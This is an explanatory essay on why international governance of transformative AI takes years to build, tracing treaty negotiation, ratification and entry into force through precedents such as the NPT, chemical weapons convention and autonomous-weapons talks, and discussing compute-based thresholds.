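# Why governance for transformative AI takes years to build, and when the work has to start

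## What has to exist before an international rule on AI can work?

Transformative AI is AI that brings a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted a name for the kind of AI it was most concerned about. It is vague because it specifies the consequences but not the sort of machine that would have them. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has spelled out what it would mean for the advances Karnofsky gives as examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs, to set off a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, admitted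 that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The vagueness does limited harm to governance, meaning the laws, agreements and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI, because proposed rules apply to things an official can observe beforehand, such as the size of a computation.

International rules on AI take time to build. The lead time of a governance measure is the time between starting to build it and the day it works.

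A country can regulate the developers on its own soil, but many proposals call for international rules, and the usual reason is competition. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee describes a prisoner's dilemma: the United States and China would both suffer if AI became uncontrollable, but each fears that the other will race ahead if it slows down alone. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for safety work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". OpenAI complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

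An international rule on AI need not include every country, because a few places hold most of the computing capacity. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, the Chinese share at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. Proposals for international rules also differ in substance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for prohibiting the development of AI vastly more capable than humans. Some people distrust the whole effort. Lee, for example, suspects that market leaders who call for restraint may also be protecting their lead.

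### One rule, from idea to operation

A hypothetical rule might forbid any training run above a set size without an agreed safety test. (A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data.) Real proposals are similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a less strict scheme, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company that rents out the chips checks the notice before giving access.

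Governments first have to decide to negotiate. This decision, called the negotiating mandate, settles the subject of the talks and where they take place. Two General Assembly resolutions, for example, convened the conference that wrote the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the rules for making treaties. A mandate can be hard to get even when many governments like the idea. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes ministers and UN officials still urging states to begin talks on a binding instrument.

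Once there is a mandate, diplomats and their technical advisers write the text. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them and settle disputes, and technical mechanisms for checking compliance. Just to word the imagined rule, the parties would have to decide what unit to measure size in, who marks the test, and whether it comes before the run, when there is no model to test yet, or at stages during it. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark.

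The computing threshold will become outdated. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) is fixed, while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an amendment needs the same formalities as the original treaty, so negotiators would do better to put the threshold in an annex that a standing body can revise. Negotiators fix the treaty's final text in a step called adoption. At a conference, this requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

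Signature comes next, usually by a minister or head of government. It expresses formal support for the text and usually does not yet bind the state to the treaty's duties, but the state must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed and then helped its developers rush through oversized training runs before the treaty took effect might violate that obligation, though it would not have broken the limit on training runs.

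A state binds itself to a treaty by ratifying it, usually after its parliament approves. The government then gives a formal document to the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The gap between signature and ratification is deliberate. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes it as a chance for states to seek approval at home and pass the necessary legislation.

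Entry into force is the date on which the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it, and only those states. The text normally requires a certain number of ratifications, and sometimes ratification by particular kinds of states. For a rule on large training runs, which states ratify would matter far more than how many. A treaty ratified by fifty states, but not by the United States or China, would cover about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

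Even then, the rule may not apply to any developer. A treaty binds states, and most developers are private companies, so legislatures have to pass national laws and regulators have to specify details such as which form to file, where to file it, and what the penalty is. The authorities can start enforcing such a law on its compliance date.

Governments will also want verification, a process for checking whether the other parties are keeping to the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that a state will often accept limits only if its counterparts do too, and that an agreement does little if nobody can detect cheating. Verification needs technical methods, many of them still unfinished, and probably an inspectorate with the staff, equipment and legal right to check compliance on site. Existing laws offer little to copy. Ansari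 finds that American, British and European arrangements have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves.

Finally, companies must be able to comply. A developer has to count the operations in a training run, file the notice, run the safety test and delay the training run until it gets an answer. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, have to know what their customers are doing with it. An agreed safety test must also exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even developers find many properties of their most capable models difficult to verify. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports one suggestion that the first threshold should depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, which could serve as the test but is far from being agreed.

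### Why proposals centre on compute

The size of a computation triggers the imagined rule. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations done on those chips. Compute governance means governing AI through its chips, its data centres and the amount of calculation it uses.

Data, algorithms and talent are much harder to control than chips. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control researchers. Chips are physical objects, so only one developer can use a given chip's capacity at a time, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out. An inspector can count chips and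 look up how many operations each performs per second. Large numbers of chips are also conspicuous because they fill industrial buildings and draw tens of megawatts of power. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* estimates that going significantly beyond today's leading models would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

Few firms can make them, either. TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These machines would be difficult to smuggle, since by Mint's account each one travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

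AI chips can be counted, but the count so far is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

A deeper objection is that compute is only a stand-in for what people worry about. A large training run may produce a harmless model, and a small run may produce a dangerous one, which becomes more likely as better methods get the same ability from fewer operations. Ansari lists ways to slip under a threshold: training a small model on a larger one's answers, retraining an existing model with little compute, or splitting a run across sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less compute, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Critics of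 licensing add that it could entrench large companies and concentrate power. Harack and colleagues still expect hardware to stay relevant, since AI cannot run without it. The case for compute is mostly that the alternatives are worse, and a rule based on it will need regular revision.

### Treaties, promises and executive agreements

Not every international commitment has to go through the whole chain, and a document's title doesn't reliably show which ones do. The United Nations guide defines a treaty, in the broad sense, as any written agreement between states or international organisations that is governed by international law and that the parties intend to be binding. A "declaration" can qualify, as the 1984 declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong did.

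Without that intention to be bound, an agreement is a non-binding commitment, which both governments and companies can make. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that in September 2026 President Trump gathered technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. The leading developers could likewise promise to follow the imagined rule, with no parliament involved. But nobody could compel them to keep the promise, and without some means of checking, each would be as unsure of its rivals as OpenAI says it is now.

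An executive agreement falls between the two in effort, but it binds under international law as a treaty does. The term is American, and it means an agreement the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for a treaty. Other governments have similar shortcuts. The UN guide describes agreements that need no ratification, and exchanges of notes, which governments sometimes use to avoid legislative approval. An executive agreement could save less effort for the imagined rule, because if the president has no existing legal power to stop a private training run, Congress has to grant it.

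Governments can also make an interim agreement, a quick and limited deal meant to hold while they prepare a durable one. Diplomats have long called this a modus vivendi.

Opinions differ on which form is achievable. The Korea Times piece describes a path from voluntary pledges to binding rules with an international enforcement body. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, and proposes an international standards body modelled on those in finance.

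### Working, waiting and the order of the steps

Part of any lead time is working time, when people do necessary work such as drafting articles, designing the safety test or training inspectors. The rest is waiting time, which passes because governments do not yet want a result. The two can look identical from outside. While a treaty is unratified, lawyers may be writing the national law, or a minister may be treating it as a low priority. Negotiators can meet on schedule and produce papers, but this is still waiting time if a government whose agreement is essential has told its delegation to concede nothing.

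The distinction between waiting and work matters because a change of political will can end waiting overnight, while work gets shorter only if someone adds people or money, finds a better method or accepts a lower standard. Much of the disagreement about when to begin is about how much of the delay is waiting. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that the institutional capacity to govern transformative AI takes years to build, so society cannot wait for the technology to arrive first. Someone who expects governments to strike decisive agreements in a crisis can reply that most of the delay is waiting, and that a serious scare would remove it. Harack and colleagues offer some support for both views, arguing that research on verification can start before any deal exists, but that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without the political will to build and install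 the results.

The order of the steps matters as well, because some have to queue and others do not.

| Step | Who acts | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating mandate | Governments, often through a UN body or an existing treaty's conference | Enough governments that want talks |
| Text and adoption | Diplomats and technical advisers | The mandate |
| Signature | Ministers or heads of government | The adopted text |
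| Ratification | Governments, usually with parliaments | The adopted text and, as a rule, signature |
| Entry into force | Ratifying states; the depositary keeps count | The ratifications that the treaty requires |
| National law | Legislatures and regulators | A text stable enough to copy into law |
| Checking system | Engineers and an inspectorate | For methods and training, nothing; for inspections, a legal right of access |
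| Company compliance | Developers and cloud providers | For record-keeping, nothing; for the rest, detailed rules |

The diplomatic steps have to happen in order, but most of the technical and organisational work can happen at the same time. Engineers could start on the safety test before any government had a mandate. Starting early is risky because the final text may call for a different test or different equipment. But it can take work off the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the shortest possible total time. If the checking system takes longer to build than the treaty takes to negotiate and ratify, and nobody starts building until the treaty is in force, even very fast diplomacy will produce a rule that no one can check until the system is finished.

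## How long do states take to negotiate a treaty, and what fills the time?

States can ratify a treaty only after negotiators adopt its text. In the cases below, reaching that point took between four and twenty years, and not every attempt succeeded. The process starts with agenda-setting, when somebody persuades governments that a subject deserves a treaty. Governments then agree a mandate, and diplomats draft a text and settle the disputes they have left until last. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, since governments had usually discussed a subject for years before anyone proposed a treaty on it.

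| Negotiation | Agenda-setting | Mandate | Drafting | Closing | Start to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 7 years 1 month, from October 1958 | November 1965 | 1 year 9 months | 10 months, to June 1968 | 9 years 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years, from April 1972 | 1984 | About 7 years | 1 year 4 months, to September 1992 | 20 years 5 months |
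| Verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | 3 years, from September 1991 | September 1994 | 6 years 6 months | 4 months, to July 2001 | No adoption; talks collapsed after 9 years 10 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, without its annex | 8 months, from March 2021 | December 2021 | 2 years 6 months | 1 year, to May 2025 | 4 years 2 months |
| Autonomous weapons | 13 years so far, from November 2013 | None to negotiate a treaty; one to "elaborate" an instrument, November 2026 | Planned for 2027 and 2028 | Not begun | No adoption yet |

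### Four earlier negotiations

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Ireland submitted a draft resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons to a UN General Assembly committee on 17 October 1958. According to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), this was the first time the Assembly had treated the issue separately. The United States produced a draft treaty almost seven years later, in August 1965. The Soviet Union produced its own five weeks after that, and in November the Assembly called on a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva to negotiate a treaty.

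The two drafts differed most on NATO. The United States had been planning a nuclear fleet that several allies would crew together, and the Soviet government saw it as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons. The Americans had dropped the plan by the end of 1966, and the two governments submitted matching drafts on 24 August 1967, according to the US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Both drafts left the article on inspections blank because the superpowers could not agree how the International Atomic Energy Agency would work alongside Euratom, which already inspected civilian nuclear plants in six West European countries. They agreed on the article in January 1968. The State Department's internal history of the talks lists later amendments from Nigeria, Sweden and others, and has a chapter on nine "problem countries", from Australia to Yugoslavia.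 The General Assembly adopted the treaty in June 1968.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took twice as long. States that signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 promised in it to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, but the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, didn't set up a working group until 1980 or begin full negotiations until 1984. From then on the delegates kept a "rolling text", a draft convention they carried over each year with the disputed passages in brackets. One of the largest disputes was about challenge inspections, which a state can demand at short notice at any site on another's territory. The United States proposed them in 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987.

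The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private chemical plants, so negotiators needed lists of chemicals, quantities above which a plant must declare them, and procedures for inspecting a plant without revealing how the company makes its products. Several governments tested the draft procedures in trial inspections at their own plants. The United States, meanwhile, wanted to keep a small part of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. It dropped this demand in May 1991, and the conference agreed on the text sixteen months later.

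Negotiators tried to do something similar for biological weapons and failed. The 1972 convention has no inspection system. Its parties had experts study possible verification measures from 1991, and in 1994 they set up a group to write a binding protocol, under which states would declare certain laboratories and plants and accept visits to them. Drug companies objected because a firm's most valuable secret may be a particular strain of microbe and the conditions in which it grows best, and a visiting inspector might learn both. The drafters responded by letting the host limit what visitors saw, but each limit also made it easier to hide a weapons programme. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's compromise text, arguing that it would expose business and defence secrets without catching cheats, and the talks collapsed.

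Besides commercial secrets, Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, names biodefence and export controls as problems, and calls all of this ordinary politics. But he adds, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, that the technology made the politics harder. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it is often in a factory full of processes that have nothing to do with weapons.

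The WHO Pandemic Agreement had a better start than any of these. In December 2021, in the second year of Covid-19, the World Health Organization's member states agreed to negotiate and set a deadline of May 2024. The hardest dispute was over a scheme in which countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for vaccines and drugs. Participating manufacturers would have to make 20 percent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic. Negotiators could not agree on how the scheme would work, so they moved it to an annex. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement without the annex in May 2025, a year late, and asked for the annex by May 2026. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, so the 2025 date in the table understates how long the negotiation took.

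### How one state can block the rest

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, as do many other security bodies. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus means the absence of a formal objection. It is weaker than unanimity, because a state can dislike parts of a text, say so for the record, and still let it pass. But a single state can block a decision by objecting at any stage, even when delegates are only adopting an agenda or deciding whether to start negotiating. The Conference on Disarmament has not held a substantive negotiation for more than 25 years. The rule also conceals how much opposition there is, since governments with the same doubts can "hide behind" the one that objects.

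States keep the consensus rule because an arms agreement achieves little if the countries with the arms reject it. They can bypass the rule by putting a treaty to a vote, but the countries that object may then stay out. When the Conference on Disarmament could not adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it with India voting against. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, but none of the nuclear-armed states took part in the talks. A majority could write a treaty on large training runs in the same way, but it would achieve little without the United States and China.

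The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, is the forum that deals with autonomous weapons. Its parties decide by consensus out of custom, not because a written rule requires it. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces the custom to the founding conference, where delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree how to vote. The UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that this precedent did not bind later meetings. Rosert argues that a simple majority could change the procedure, but the parties have never tried. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions instead negotiated outside the CCW and concluded their treaties in 1997 and 2008.

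### Autonomous weapons, from 2013 to 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. In 2013, after a UN human rights expert had reported on such weapons, the CCW's parties agreed to hold a meeting about them. The meeting took place on 13–16 May 2014 and had a modest mandate to "discuss the questions" that the technology raised, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). The parties held two more informal meetings, and in 2016 they created a formal group of governmental experts, which could recommend options but not negotiate a treaty.

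The group agreed on eleven guiding principles by 2019. It then met for twenty days in 2021 but adopted no substantive report. By 2023 its members had converged on the idea that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, which existing law already implied. The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists sessions totaling 62 days between 2017 and 2023. Delegations also work between sessions, but that is little meeting time for a subject that many of them called urgent.

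Disputes over procedure took up some of the later meetings. In 2023, Russia objected to letting observers such as the Red Cross and campaign groups speak in formal session (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). A year later, it accepted the rules of procedure only on condition that observers have a smaller role, and the whole three-day meeting had to proceed informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Both reports come from a group that campaigns for disarmament. The General Assembly, where states can vote, opened a second track by holding consultations in 2025, but its resolution specified that these would support the expert group's work.

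Supporters of a treaty saw their best chance in the CCW's review conference of November 2026. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in a General Assembly committee (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). When the conference opened in Geneva, about 100 countries backed legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026).

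Over the next few days the text shrank. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes almost hour by hour, from the point of view of a group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening the operative parts were in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody present seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its chief delegate is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

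The parties thus gave themselves until 2028 to draft an instrument, but they have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to News's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Løvold thinks states that are serious about a treaty will now have to negotiate it outside the CCW. In 2021, Rosert expected the same if that year's conference failed to start negotiations. It failed to do so, but the talks were still in the CCW five years later, probably because a treaty without the main arms producers would not restrict their weapons.

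### The UN's work on AI in general

After six years of work on civilian AI, the UN has progressed only as far as a forum for discussion. In his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, Guterres called for AI that is trustworthy, safe and based on human rights, and a year later he proposed a Global Digital Compact. Member states negotiated the Compact in 2024 and adopted it that September. It is non-binding, but it provided for two new bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments regularly meet to discuss it.

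Setting up the two bodies, neither of which can make rules, took almost two more years. The General Assembly passed the founding resolution in August 2025, and the Panel's 40 members first met in early 2026. They presented a preliminary report on 1 July, at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

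Diplomats spent much of this time learning. The United Nations Foundation (2026), a charity that supports the UN and ran some of the briefings, recalls that many delegations in the Compact talks were working on the substance of AI governance for the first time. They needed informal sessions with engineers and companies where they could ask basic questions without political risk. Governments also started from different assumptions. Some wanted light regulation, others wanted strong safeguards, and many cared most about not being left behind. The Foundation takes the result as proof that consensus on AI is possible, but it shows this only for a non-binding document.

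Guterres asked for much more at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, where he called for a global framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this would include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

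States could negotiate another document like the Compact in a year, but no binding treaty among the cases here was finished that quickly. The NPT took two years and seven months from mandate to adoption, and the Pandemic Agreement took nearly three and a half years. No mandate exists for a global AI treaty. The Council of Europe did finish a binding AI convention in 2024, but far fewer states negotiated it. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present climate, and Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, calls agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

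### Slow or unwilling?

After the Geneva conference, Brazil's ambassador complained that "diplomats are very slow", as Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Diplomats may be slow because their governments want them to be. If so, the durations in the table reflect governments' reluctance and are weak evidence of how fast states could act on AI once they wanted to.

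Political disagreement, rather than technical work, seems to fill much of the time. Russia's delegates needed no more time or expertise to accept the word "negotiate". Seven governments thought 25 days of talks could produce a draft protocol on autonomous weapons. Even if it took four times as long, that would be only 100 days out of thirteen years. Daley's account of the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks is similar. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept, not seismologists' calculations.

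But unwillingness can't be the whole explanation, because agreement on a text has not always followed quickly once it ended. The superpowers settled their main quarrel over the NPT by the end of 1966 and still needed about eighteen months to finish the treaty. The chemical weapons negotiators needed five years after the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections, though American reservations account for some of that time. The Pandemic Agreement is the hardest case for the objection to explain. Governments had just lived through a pandemic and had set themselves a deadline, yet they overran it with the most difficult part unwritten. One could reply that rich countries did not really want to share vaccines, but that counts any disagreement about terms as unwillingness, when resolving such disagreements is the purpose of negotiating.

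States' willingness to sign also depends on what they would have to give up or risk, and technical problems affect this. The Americans wanted inspections in 1963 partly because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. In the biological weapons talks, nobody had a way to check a factory without seeing its secrets, which made an already reluctant government less willing to agree. Limits on AI training could run into the same problem, because an inspector checking how a data centre has used its chips may also learn how a developer trains its models.

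Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, makes the strongest case that the major powers will stay unwilling to negotiate a treaty, at least until something goes wrong. He argues that the United States has little to gain from one. Most of the leading developers are American, so it can regulate them at home, and most of what it wants from other countries is unrelated to AI. A process led by China would fail without American backing, because countries would fear losing access to American chips and models if they joined. Both powers guard their best models closely and would have much to lose from inspection. Smaller powers have too little leverage to push either of them into a treaty.

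Leicht also argues that slowness can itself make negotiations fail. He expects governments to realise the importance of AI in several jolts, each of which will change what they want. Negotiators who start with deepfakes and copyright may find, two years later, that their leaders care about military advantage and no longer trust the compromises that junior officials made. Leicht thinks the European Union's AI Act almost failed for this reason when AI became a matter for heads of government midway through the negotiations. He therefore expects narrow agreements after a shock, and wants short, usable texts ready for that moment. This leaves open whether crisis deals can be fast enough, but it implies that some of the work can be done beforehand.

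Events since Leicht wrote partly support him. At a Security Council meeting on advanced AI in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The two countries did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents, about the size of agreement Leicht predicts. His claim that governments share no awareness of the subject looks weaker now, since 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five four years earlier. But this awareness has not brought the United States and China, the two powers that matter most, any closer on global rules.

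### How much of the time was work

Negotiators spent most of the NPT's first seven years waiting, as well as 1966, when the dispute over the NATO fleet stalled the talks. The final eighteen months were mostly work. In the chemical weapons talks, the years from 1972 to 1984 were largely waiting. The period from 1984 to 1987 is harder to classify, because the superpowers were deadlocked over inspections while their delegates wrote articles that ended up in the convention. Negotiators were able to finish in the sixteen months after May 1991 only because the rolling text was already nearly complete.

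The biological weapons talks involved years of real work, but they failed when one government rejected the result. The pandemic negotiations were nearly all work, if hard bargaining counts. On autonomous weapons, states spent the first few years learning about the technology and agreeing on terminology, but since about 2019 most of the delay has been waiting. The UN's general work on AI has combined learning, setting up institutions and following the General Assembly's annual calendar, and nobody has yet tested whether member states would accept a binding rule.

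Excluding the waiting, the treaties that states finished took between eighteen months and five years of work. The NPT is at the short end because its text is brief and leaves the details of inspection to later agreements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The negotiators of a compute treaty could also defer those details, but they would then need a second negotiation, like the one over the pandemic annex. If they wanted the inspection rules in the treaty itself, the chemical convention would be the closer precedent, because its inspectors also enter working private plants with secrets to protect.

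## Why can a signed treaty wait years before it binds anyone?

A signed treaty can wait for years because neither ratification nor entry into force normally has a deadline. Almost a hundred states signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after negotiators finished it in 1997, but it did not enter into force until 2005. Until then, its emissions targets bound none of them, as Haftel and Thompson (2011) point out in *Delayed Ratification*.

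### From signature to ratification

Ratification is mostly office work. Officials translate the text and check it against national law, ministries decide which of them will carry it out and pay for it, and lawyers draft a bill if the law has to change. Where the constitution requires it, the government then asks parliament for approval. Finally, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs the document that goes to the depositary.

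*Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) summarises the findings of a League of Nations committee that investigated why signed treaties took so long to become binding. The committee blamed slow administration, badly prepared texts, crowded parliamentary timetables, problems that nobody noticed until after signature, the need for new laws or money, and lack of interest. These explanations still apply. When governments lack interest, the treaty simply waits, but most of the other delays are time spent on work, although a government in a hurry can move a treaty up the parliamentary queue.

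The formal requirements for ratification vary widely. Some governments can ratify a treaty without parliament's approval, while Haftel and Thompson mention an investment treaty that needed approval from two federal chambers and three regional governments in Belgium.

The United States has one of the most demanding ratification processes. The president sends the signed treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can hold hearings, propose conditions or delay it indefinitely. If the treaty reaches the full Senate, two thirds of the senators present must vote for it. When all hundred attend, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Korula cites a calculation that the 34 senators from the seventeen smallest states represented about 7 percent of the population. Even if the Senate approves the treaty, the president may still decide not to ratify it.

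Delay can also prevent a treaty from being ratified at all. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Caldwell, whose study Korula summarises, thinks the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if it had voted before news broke of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

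The European Union can ratify treaties in its own name. Ministers from the member states authorise the European Commission to negotiate, and later authorise signature. For the EU to ratify, the Commission must propose a decision, the European Parliament must consent if the treaty covers subjects on which it helps to make law, and the ministers must then adopt the decision. The EU followed this process for the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that deals with human rights. The Commission got its negotiating mandate in November 2022 and proposed ratification in June 2025, nine months after the EU signed (Hoxtell, 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). Ratification took another eleven months, even though the EU already had an AI law that met the convention's requirements.

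### How many ratifications, and whose?

A treaty's text sets the threshold of ratifications it needs to enter into force. If the threshold is low, the treaty starts early, and its members can hold meetings, hire staff and begin to interpret the rules. But they also accept limits that their competitors have not. A high threshold protects them from that, although it makes the start date depend on the slowest governments.

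Negotiators can also make a treaty's entry into force depend on the ratifying states' share of the activity it regulates. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) gives two examples from commodity agreements. One on copper needed states with 80 percent of the trade, and one on jute needed 60 percent. The Kyoto Protocol combined both methods. It required 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the protocol could not reach that share without Russia, which gave Russia bargaining power. Mazzega reports in *Environmental ratification moves* that Russia is thought to have ratified in return for support for joining the World Trade Organization.

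The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty went further and listed 44 states that must all ratify it before it enters into force. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and has been open for signature since September 1996. The listed states all had nuclear reactors and belonged to the conference that negotiated the treaty. Several nuclear powers wanted to be sure that the ban would also bind India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected to being on the list and never signed.

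President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but could not get the 67 Senate votes needed to ratify it, and in 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, Russia, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. The treaty is therefore still not in force, despite more than 170 other ratifications.

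The treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring network already operates, and in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. But the other nuclear powers refrained voluntarily, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

Negotiators of a treaty on large training runs could have it take effect once countries with a set share of the world's AI computing capacity have ratified it. The United States has about 75 percent of that capacity and China 15, so a threshold of 70 percent would let the United States bring the treaty into force alone. Any threshold above 85 percent would require both countries to ratify, giving each a veto over the start date. That may be unavoidable, but the test-ban treaty shows the risk of giving the same veto to dozens of other governments whose participation matters less.

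### Acting before entry into force

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if its text allows this or the negotiating states agree in some other way. A state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

Provisional application can last a long time. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, but applied only provisionally. The EU and Canada began applying most of their trade agreement provisionally in 2017, years before all the EU's national parliaments had voted on it. The jute agreement counted governments applying it provisionally towards the threshold for taking effect, so a government could help bring it into force before completing its own approval.

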